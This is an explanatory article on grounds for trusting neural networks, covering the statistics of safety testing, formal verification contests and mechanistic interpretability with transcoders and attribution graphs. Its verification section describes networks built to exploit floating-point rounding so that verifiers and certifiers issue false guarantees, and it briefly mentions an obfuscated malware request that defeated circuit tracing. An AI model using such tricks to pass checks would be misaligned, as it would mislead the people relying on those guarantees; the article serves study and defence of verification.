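# Formal Verification, Mechanistic Interpretation and Heuristic Arguments as Grounds for Trusting Neural Networks

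## Why is testing a neural network not enough to trust it?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. In most cases, nobody can tell what the program will do by reading its weights, so developers judge it mainly by testing it on many inputs and counting the failures. Researchers have also developed three ways to argue about a network's behaviour from its weights. Formal verification proves that a stated property holds. Mechanistic interpretation works out what the network computes and how. Heuristic arguments estimate how often a given behaviour occurs, assuming the network contains no structure beyond what someone has pointed out.

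### What a network computes

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a network as a graph of simple operations on real numbers. Some of these operations are affine, meaning they multiply their inputs by constants and add a constant, as in 2x + 1. The others are activation functions, which are nonlinear. Without them, the whole network would be equivalent to a single affine operation. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns 0 for a negative number and leaves any other number unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The activation of a unit in the network is the value it produces on a given input.

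Most networks arrange their units in layers, with hidden layers between the input and the output. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every unit receives the outputs of all the units in the previous layer. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe an MLP as alternating between two steps, multiplying a vector by a matrix of weights and applying the activation function to each entry. With one hidden layer and ReLU as the activation function, this gives M(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x).

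A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, represents each word or word piece in a sequence as a vector of numbers and updates these vectors over many layers. A typical layer combines an MLP with an attention step, which determines how much information each position takes from the others.

An input distribution is an assumption about how likely each input is, for example how often users send a chatbot each kind of request. A network's failure rate is defined only relative to an input distribution.

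A very small MLP will serve as a running example. It has one input x, two hidden ReLU units and one output y:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x drawn uniformly from the interval [−1, 1].

The first-layer weights are 1 and −1, and both output weights are 1, so the output y equals the absolute value of x. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the same formula as a very simple way to compute an absolute value with ReLU neurons. The question for all three methods is whether y can exceed 1.2. The answer is obvious to anyone who recognises the absolute value, so the example is useful for comparing how each method reaches an answer and what form that answer takes.

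### What a clean test run establishes

Suppose a tester draws N inputs independently from the input distribution, runs the network on each and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^N. For small p, that probability drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medicine has relied on it for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

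By this rule, 3,000 runs without a failure support a failure rate below one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million such runs. The 95 percent describes the procedure, in that a network that fails on one in a thousand inputs would still get through 3,000 runs without a failure about one time in twenty. Measuring a small rate takes more runs than bounding it. To estimate a rate of one in a million to within roughly 10 percent, a tester has to collect about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million runs.

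Current safety tests are much smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight evaluation suites for language models, the largest of which had 2,100 items. A clean result on all 2,100 would bound the failure rate at about one in 700. For AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts, the bound is 0.57 percent, and a model with a true harm rate of one in a thousand would pass all 520 prompts 59 percent of the time. Kaur finds that such tests are still useful for more common failures. If a harm occurs about once in a hundred prompts, requiring 299 clean trials keeps the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5 percent.

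Rare failures matter when a system is used at large scale or when each failure is severe. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study failure probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where plain sampling is computationally infeasible, and point out that large-scale use can make unlikely events certain to happen eventually. A service that handles 100 million requests a day with a failure rate of one in a million would fail about 100 times a day. On severity, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) gives an example in which any control policy that fails more than once in 10⁸ miles has a negative expected return. Under the rule of three, testing would then require about 300 million miles without a failure.

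Testing every input is not feasible either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts only ten pieces long.

A tester can do better than random sampling by searching for failures. The adversarial method in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* found failures with 198 times fewer samples than random testing in one case and 3,100 times fewer in another. A failure found this way is conclusive. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret, because its weight as evidence depends on how often the same search would succeed against an unsafe network and how often against an acceptable one. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If a search succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful search cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the second rate is 85 percent, the factor is only 1.5. To find the rate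 for unsafe models, a laboratory has to try the search on a reference model that has the dangerous capability, and Kaur reports that almost no laboratories publish the result.

The rule of three also requires independent trials, but test prompts often come in families of paraphrases, and a model that fails on one paraphrase is more likely to fail on the others. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, a standard correction gives an effective number of trials equal to the actual number divided by 1.9. It can also be unclear what counts as one trial. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 held-out prompts and disclosed that its Claude 2 model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of the prompts. As Kaur notes, the published figures support a failure rate per prompt but not per response, and users receive individual responses.

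In practice, testers find failures, fix them and keep testing. A tester who restarts the count after each fix, or who continues until the bound looks good enough, no longer has 95 percent confidence in it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen. Its procedure updates the bound after every test, and the guarantee holds whenever the developer decides to stop. On a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, it gave tighter bounds than simple versions of the classical estimator for this problem, which dates from 1953. This improves the statistics of testing, but it still yields a probability, and the basic version assumes independent draws from a fixed deployment distribution.

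That assumption about the distribution is, in my reading of the evidence, the one that more data cannot repair.

The bound holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled from. In the example network, 3,000 draws of x from [−1, 1] with no output above 1.2 would bound the rate of such outputs at one in a thousand. But the network returns 1.5 when x is 1.5, which no number of draws from [−1, 1] would reveal. Kaur describes an extreme case in which the failing inputs almost never occur in the test distribution but make up nearly all of the traffic after release, so a network can pass every test and fail almost every user. Applying a test result after release therefore requires an assumption about how the two distributions are related. Li and colleagues extend their method to test tasks from a different distribution, but only where the developer knows how the two distributions differ.

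Some evidence suggests that test prompts differ widely from what users send in practice. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and one other, against 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Because the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

### Three kinds of claim

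Testing supports claims of the form "with at most this probability". Someone deciding whether to trust a network may want a claim of the form "for every input in this set", or one of the form "for this reason". For the example network, the three would read as follows:

- For every x in [−1, 1], y is at most 1.2.
- When x is uniform on [−1, 1], y exceeds 1.2 with probability at most 0.001.
- The output stays at or below 1.2 because of what the two hidden units compute.

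The claim that a network fails on no input in a set is stronger than a claim about its probability of failure on that set. If it is true, the failure rate is zero under every distribution confined to the set, including one chosen by an attacker. A low failure rate under one distribution gives no such guarantee, because an attacker who knows a failing input can enter it deliberately, even if it turns up only once in a billion random draws. The stronger claim is also easier to refute, since a single failure disproves it, however harmless and unlikely, while a claim about the probability of failure can still be true.

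An explanation of why a network behaves as it does can give grounds for expecting the same behaviour on untested inputs, and it can indicate where that behaviour will stop. But a correct explanation of one part of the network may leave out another part that changes the output, and a verbal explanation does not by itself quantify the behaviour.

### Three approaches

Formal verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of the allowed inputs and the required outputs, and tries to prove mathematically that the network meets it for every allowed input. The main assumption is that the specification captures what people care about. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* notes that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat correctly, but narrower properties can be specified, such as that a collision-avoidance network should turn an aircraft right when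 an intruder approaches from the left. Size is another obstacle, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks of more than a few million neurons as still a challenge. In the example, the verifier must prove that y ≤ 1.2 for every x in [−1, 1], or find an x for which y > 1.2.

Mechanistic interpretation tries to explain why a network behaves as it does. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), understanding a network's mechanisms should let people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve other practical goals with it. Researchers often break the network into parts, propose what each part does and test the proposal. This approach assumes that the chosen parts are the ones that matter and that the description matches the computation. These assumptions are difficult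 to check, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted metrics for faithfulness and completeness among the field's main problems. In the example, a mechanistic interpretation would need to explain what each hidden unit contributes to y and whether those contributions keep y at or below 1.2.

Heuristic arguments estimate a probability, as testing does, but they deduce it from the network's structure. Much of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and colleagues are based. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof has to bound every interaction between the parts of a network, even incidental ones, while a heuristic argument assumes the parts don't interact until someone points out an interaction. Its conclusion can therefore be revised.

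ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simplified example of how this could help. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and that the system's structure shows they are independent. The probability of the catastrophe is then their product, 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly 3 million samples, while estimating the catastrophe's probability directly would take about 10¹⁸. This shortcut works only because the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. For the example network, a heuristic argument has to estimate the probability that y exceeds 1.2 when x is uniform on [−1, 1].

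## What can formal verification prove about a trained network?

A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) states the problem as a yes-or-no question: does the network avoid the forbidden outputs on every allowed input? If the answer is no, the verifier usually provides a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A yes usually covers infinitely many inputs, so trust in it depends on trust in the verifier.

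*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and as complete if it declares every true property true. A verifier may also answer "unknown" when it can't decide, which lets it stay sound but can make it incomplete. A program that searches for counterexamples and answers yes whenever it finds none is complete, because a true property has no counterexamples, but it is not sound, because the search can miss one. Soundness matters more for a safety claim, because an unsound verifier can approve a network that violates the property, while an incomplete one only fails to prove some true properties.

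### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU unit has two modes, off for negative inputs and on for positive ones. If a verifier fixes the mode of every unit, the network becomes affine, and searching for a counterexample means solving a set of linear inequalities, which computers do efficiently. But the number of possible mode combinations doubles with each unit. The running example has four combinations, while a network with 300 ReLU units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

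In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. One way to see why is to encode 3-SAT, a known hard problem, as a network. A 3-SAT problem consists of conditions such as "a or b or not c" on true-or-false variables, and asks whether some assignment satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) returns 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. Other units can check that each variable is really 0 or 1, since ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero on [0, 1] only at the two ends. The 3-SAT problem has a solution exactly when some input in this range makes all these checks zero. A verifier that was exact and fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such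 algorithm exists.

This result concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. The contest includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems in this general way, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. It also includes ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, which Katz and colleagues used as their case study. In the original experiments, questions about these networks took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds each.

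NP-completeness means that nobody can guarantee in advance that a proof will be found in reasonable time, even when the property is true. The difficulty depends on how a network computes its function as well as on which function it computes. One of the contest's benchmarks uses networks that have been rewritten to compute the same function with more units whose mode varies over the input set. On this benchmark, the contest's third-placed tool left 22 percent of the questions unanswered, and the fourth-placed tool left 10 percent.

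### Bounding the running example

Practical verifiers compute bounds instead of listing combinations. The method that takes the least compute, interval bound propagation, passes a range of values through the network one operation at a time. In the running example, x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x. ReLU turns that range into [0, 1] for each hidden unit, and adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. This bound is sound, because y never leaves the range, but it doesn't prove that y ≤ 1.2, so the verifier returns "unknown". For y to reach 2, both units would have to output 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. The bound is loose because the intervals don't record that both units depend on the same x.

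Linear relaxation keeps that record. It bounds each ReLU by straight lines in the unit's input. When the input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph and has the formula u(z − l)/(u − l). For the range [−1, 1], this is (z + 1)/2, so the two hidden units satisfy:

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and the sum is 1, so y ≤ 1 for every allowed x, which proves the property. The bound is as tight as possible, since y equals 1 at x = 1.

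The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope from 0 to 1. The choice of slope can determine whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the verifier must prove that y never falls below −0.5. With slope 1 for the first unit and slope 0 for the second, it obtains only y ≥ x, which allows values down to −1, so the proof fails. With equal slopes, it obtains y ≥ 0, which is enough for the proof. The most successful tool in the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN, tunes its bounds by gradient ascent, which is related to the procedure used to train networks.

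In deeper networks, the looseness of the lines accumulates, and a single pass often fails. Branch and bound then splits the problem into smaller ones until a fast method can settle each of them. In the running example, even the interval method works after a split at x = 0. On [0, 1], the second unit is always 0 and the first is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the other half, and therefore for every allowed input.

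A poorly chosen split leads to more splitting. Splitting at x = 0.5 settles the right-hand piece, but on [−1, 0.5] the intervals still allow y to reach 1.5. The verifier has to split again, for instance at −0.25, before every piece passes. With thousands of inputs, splitting the input ranges soon becomes impractical, so many verifiers split on ReLU units instead, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs for small problems and ReLU units for larger networks.

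If the property were false, no amount of splitting would prove it. If the limit had been 0.9, the verifier would have needed to find a counterexample such as x = 1. Several tools therefore begin with a quick search for counterexamples and try to prove the property only if the search fails.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal contest entry, gives an idea of how much branching adds. It searches for counterexamples, tries linear relaxation and stops without branching. According to Ladner and colleagues, it produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, which branches. Branching explains only part of the difference, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

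### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The contest has grown quickly. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 the organisers ranked 13 tools, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, answered 3,164 questions (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two developers at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. PyRAT answered 2,679, and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, answered 2,637.

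The 94 percent averages over very unequal questions. Nearly a third of them come from safeNLP, a benchmark whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters, and without it the share is 91 percent. On the other hand, the designers of several image benchmarks removed questions that a simple method could already settle, which makes those results look worse than they would on ordinary test images. The results of α,β-CROWN on selected benchmarks show the range:

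| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Property | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Turn advisories satisfy stated rules | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Every point in a box of sentence representations gets the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Image label survives changes to between one pixel and all pixels | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Image label survives small pixel changes | 177 of 200 |
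| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Image label survives small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Image label survives small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | Image label survives small pixel changes | 36 of 45 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters, and all 18 of its properties were proved, but some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. For the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most of their weights to 1 and −1, the tools in the contest found 36 counterexamples and proved no properties.

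Transformers remain hard to verify even when they are tiny, because attention multiplies activations together and uses functions that are harder to bound than ReLU. The two vision transformers in the contest have two and three layers. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. They classify about 60 percent of images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 61.5 percent of the properties and Vibecheck 55.5 percent. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200, a result that Ladner and colleagues do not explain. The benchmark's designers had removed most properties with counterexamples, and caution that the benchmark may therefore not expose an unsound verifier. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

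No verifier yet handles a complete language model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to parts of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and found that the tools do not scale to the whole model. They had to construct a separate input set for each layer because they could not carry one set from the prompt through the network. In the safeNLP benchmark, a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only a small classifier that takes the list as input. A proof covers a box of such lists, some of which may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may not be a text that anyone could type.

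Verifiers also contain bugs. The organisers marked 94 of NeuralSAT's answers as incorrect and one of α,β-CROWN's. These totals can include invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs because anyone can detect them by running the network. To catch false proofs, the contest includes some networks whose correct answers the designers know in advance. In the longer term, the organisers want to require every "yes" answer to come with a proof that a separate program can check, which would reduce the amount of code users have to trust.

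### Certified training and its cost

Networks are much easier to verify if their developers train them for it. Certified training places a small range around each training example, propagates bounds through the network, and adjusts the weights to improve the worst output that the bounds allow. MTL-IBP, the method behind the most recent contest figures, computes this worst-case objective with interval bounds and combines it with ordinary training on adversarial examples. Training on interval bounds alone tends to restrict the network more than necessary, because the bounds overstate how much its output can vary.

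Researchers measure the result by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label. A radius of 2/255 allows each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, to move by up to two steps. Ladner and colleagues report these figures for the smaller networks in a benchmark on certified training:

| Dataset and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
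|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and conventional networks have exceeded 95 percent accuracy on it for years. Those networks have different designs, so the comparison is loose, but the loss of accuracy is clearly large. The loss also grows with the radius. Ordinary accuracy falls by 26 percentage points between 2/255 and 8/255, even though a change of 8/255 is still hard for a person to see.

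Some of the shortfall in certified accuracy comes from the verifier. Of the 60,000 properties tested on the six networks in this benchmark, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 undecided after 1,000 seconds each. For a wider CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, it ran out of time on 14 percent of the properties. That network's certified accuracy is 60.3 percent, lower than the smaller network's 66.0 percent, but it would be 74.6 percent if all the undecided properties were true. The reported figures therefore don't show which network is more robust.

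### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number to a limited precision and rounds after every operation. In an example from Szász and colleagues, the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because a single-precision number can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. The result also depends on the order of operations, which parallel hardware may change from one run to the next.

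Their calculation can make the network in the running example exceed its proven bound. Suppose someone adds the term 1 − (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴) to the output. In real arithmetic the term is zero, so y still equals the absolute value of x and the proof that y ≤ 1.2 is still correct. In single precision, with the operations done in the order written, the term is 1, so the network returns 2 when x is 1. Szász and colleagues used this principle to build networks that detect the precision or order of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed network's output correctly. Doing the verifier's calculations in exact arithmetic would not help, because the proof would still be about a different computation from the one that runs.

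*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives some evidence of how much this matters without an attacker. Murray examined a certifier that uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's outputs can change as the input changes. The certifier approves an input if the winning class leads every other class by more than this constant times the permitted distance. It calculates in exact fractions, and Murray and two co-authors had formally verified it in earlier work. Murray still found inputs that it wrongly certified on all three image classifiers tested, but only for permitted distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances researchers normally use, a search around the certified test images found no false certificates.

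Murray then tampered with the weights of one of these classifiers, which recognises handwritten digits, by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel, but in floating point they leave large rounding errors. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. A search showed that 24 of those certificates were false. The same manipulation produced 370 false certificates on the CIFAR-10 model, 7.9 percent of those issued. Both counts are minimums, because the search could have missed some false certificates.

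Rounding therefore looks like a small problem at the usual distances for networks that nobody has tampered with. It is more serious for a buyer who gets both a network and its certificate from someone with a reason to deceive.

One remedy, from Murray, is to calculate how far rounding could move the outputs for any input within the permitted distance, and require the winning class to lead by that much more. This version rejects every certificate that the searches refuted. It still takes milliseconds per input, and it loses few certificates except on the CIFAR-10 model, where measurements before deployment recover most of them. Murray checked the underlying theory with Rocq, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, but the Python code that applies it is unverified. The theory covers simple layered networks with ReLU and similar activation functions, on hardware that follows the standard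 rounding rules. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another option, since its rounding errors are easier to bound.

The contest organisers also had to deal with rounding. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small margin, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets the specification with no margin when the organisers run it in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results in other environments.

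### How far a local proof reaches

Researchers most often prove local robustness, which means that every input within a small distance of a chosen input receives the same label. In the running example, a comparable claim is that y stays within 0.1 of 0.5 for all x between 0.4 and 0.6. This claim is true and easy to prove, but it would also be true of a network that matched the absolute value up to x = 0.6 and then climbed to 100.

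For images, the proven region is small. A photograph brightened by three steps out of 255 lies outside a radius of 2/255, so the proof no longer applies. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel usually has the same effect. A contest benchmark on robot vision uses more realistic changes, but these are camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, the task is to prove that a digit classifier handles every distorted image that a second, trained network generates within a given range. This covers more natural changes, but the proof's relevance depends on how realistic the generated images are.

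Local robustness also doesn't guarantee that the label is right. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. Certified accuracy corrects for this by counting a robust image only if the network labels it correctly, but it is an average over a test set. The proof for each image is certain, but the expectation that two-thirds of new images would also pass depends on sampling and on the same assumption about the input distribution that limits ordinary tests.

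A developer can avoid part of this problem by running the certifier on each new input. Murray's check is fast enough for that, and the study applied it to an entire test set of 500,000 instances. The user then learns that a small disturbance would not have changed this answer. That helps against an attacker who makes tiny changes, but it gives no reason to believe the answer.

Strict local robustness may be the wrong property to verify for language models. Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word in each test sentence with a dictionary synonym and found that GPT-2's most likely next word changed in 21 percent of cases. Strict local robustness is false in those cases, so no sound verifier could prove it. Some of the changes may be harmless, because a sentence can have several acceptable continuations.

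Proofs can cover wider regions when the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, and engineers can write rules for whole ranges of them. In another contest benchmark, cersyve, the task is to determine whether a safety condition for a control system holds at every state within stated limits. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The cersyve networks have between two and six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. A proof of this kind covers every situation within the stated limits, including those that no tester thought of. Such proofs are possible because engineers could describe the relevant situations as ranges of a few numbers. Nobody has found a comparable description for the set of all photographs of a pedestrian or all requests for dangerous information.

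## What does a mechanistic interpretation establish, and how is it tested?

The running example has a short, complete interpretation. The first hidden unit outputs x when x is positive, the second outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs 0 otherwise. Their sum, y, is therefore the absolute value of x, so y cannot exceed 1.2 on [−1, 1]. The interpretation also predicts that y will exceed 1.2 when x is above 1.2 or below −1.2, while a proof for [−1, 1] does not cover those inputs.

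The parts of a language model rarely have such clear roles, so researchers first have to find parts that they can describe.

### Features and circuits

The activations of a layer with n units are n numbers, which define a point in n-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in this space, or a single unit, that stands for something recognisable, such as a mention of a particular person. Single units often make poor features because they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than units spreads each concept over many units, so the directions overlap. Finding a feature is only a start, because information can be present in a layer without anyone knowing how the network uses it to produce an output (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*).

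A circuit is a part of the network claimed to be responsible for a given behaviour. It takes the same inputs as the full network and produces the same kind of output, but uses fewer components. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) measures a circuit's error as the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

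A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that looks for features in superposition. Its input is the vector a of activations at one point in the model, and its output is an approximation â of the same vector:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

The vector f usually has many more entries than a. Each entry gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W₂ gives that feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

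‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … ),

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises active features, so that only a few are active at a time. Developers usually fix the length of the columns of W₂. Otherwise training could evade the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.

The penalty causes reconstruction error even in the running example, where the two hidden activations are already ideal features because at most one is active for any x. With b₂ set to zero, the best reconstruction of an activation h is h − λ/2, or 0 if h is smaller than λ/2. If λ is 0.1, the autoencoder turns an activation of 0.5 into 0.45 and reconstructs both activations as 0 for every x between −0.05 and 0.05. Newer designs reduce this shrinkage, but some reconstruction error remains in practice.

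A transcoder imitates the computation of one of the model's MLP layers, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes what a layer contains. The transcoder reads the MLP layer's input and predicts its output from a few active features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the squared prediction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

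For an 18-layer language model, their largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each word piece, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, a transcoder with 30 million features had an average of 235 active and an error of 21.7 percent.

These errors compound when the transcoder replaces the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model that keeps the 18-layer model's attention steps but uses the transcoder's output in place of every MLP's. The replacement model's most likely next word piece matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, which removed the easiest cases. The result shows that the features alone often fail to reproduce the model's output, but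 it doesn't measure agreement on ordinary text.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes how the model arrived at one output on one prompt. To build it, the researchers add the transcoder's errors on that prompt back into the replacement model. They also hold fixed the attention pattern and the scaling factors that the model applies to its activations. The correction guarantees that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, so this agreement is not evidence for the explanation.

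The nodes of the graph are the word pieces of the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs and the errors. An edge from feature s to feature t has the value

A = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t),

and the edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace their origin. A full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. Researchers then label the remaining features by hand and group similar ones.

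For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98 instead of 95. The first digit was still right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. The researchers then reversed the features for a number ending in 9. By the same reasoning the answer should have been 92, but the model answered 91. The separate paths seem real, but the explanation doesn't predict every result.

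The broader tests also gave mixed results. Across pairs of features, the influence assigned by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature (1 would mean the same ordering). One layer after a change, the corrected replacement model and the original moved in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

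Some computations hardly appear in the graphs. Because the attention pattern is fixed, the graph for a multiple-choice question shows that the model answered B because B was marked as correct, but not how it identified the correct option. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although Haiku's decision to answer a question can depend on suppressing a feature that represents being unable to answer. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. This matters for safety because attackers choose unusual inputs, and a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do badly on them. Anthropic's researchers say the graphs have given them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

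Researchers can also mislabel features. Addition features are unusually easy to check, because researchers can plot each feature's activity over all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues found numerous mistakes in the labels they had given these features from example texts alone. They had mistaken a feature for "6 plus 9" for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They expect such distinctions to be even harder to make for features related to refusals, where no complete plot is available.

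Other researchers can now build such graphs. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) presents an open library for finding and testing feature circuits, and its developers tried the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### Testing by intervention

An explanation that fits a network's outputs may still describe the wrong computation, so researchers test it by changing activations inside the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces the activation with one recorded on a different input. If the output changes, the component affects the behaviour on that input. If the output stays the same, the component may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may have compensated for the change.

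To test a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it. If the model still produces the same output, the circuit is sufficient for the tested inputs under the chosen kind of ablation. *Position* (2026), which calls on interpretability researchers to disclose their assumptions, lists further conditions for a causal claim. The targeted components must account for all the causal pathways, patching must not activate dormant parallel circuits, and the measured quantity must reflect the property of interest.

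Suppose a researcher samples only positive inputs from the running example and proposes the first unit, ReLU(x), as the complete circuit. Setting the second unit to zero doesn't change the output on any sampled input, so the circuit passes with a perfect score. But on every negative input, the circuit returns 0 while the network returns a positive number.

The choice of replacement value matters too:

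| Replacement for the second unit | Output at x = 0.5 | Output at x = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the full network) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Zero | 0.5 | 0 |
| Its mean over [0, 1], which is 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Its mean over [−1, 1], which is 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Its value at x = −1, which is 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

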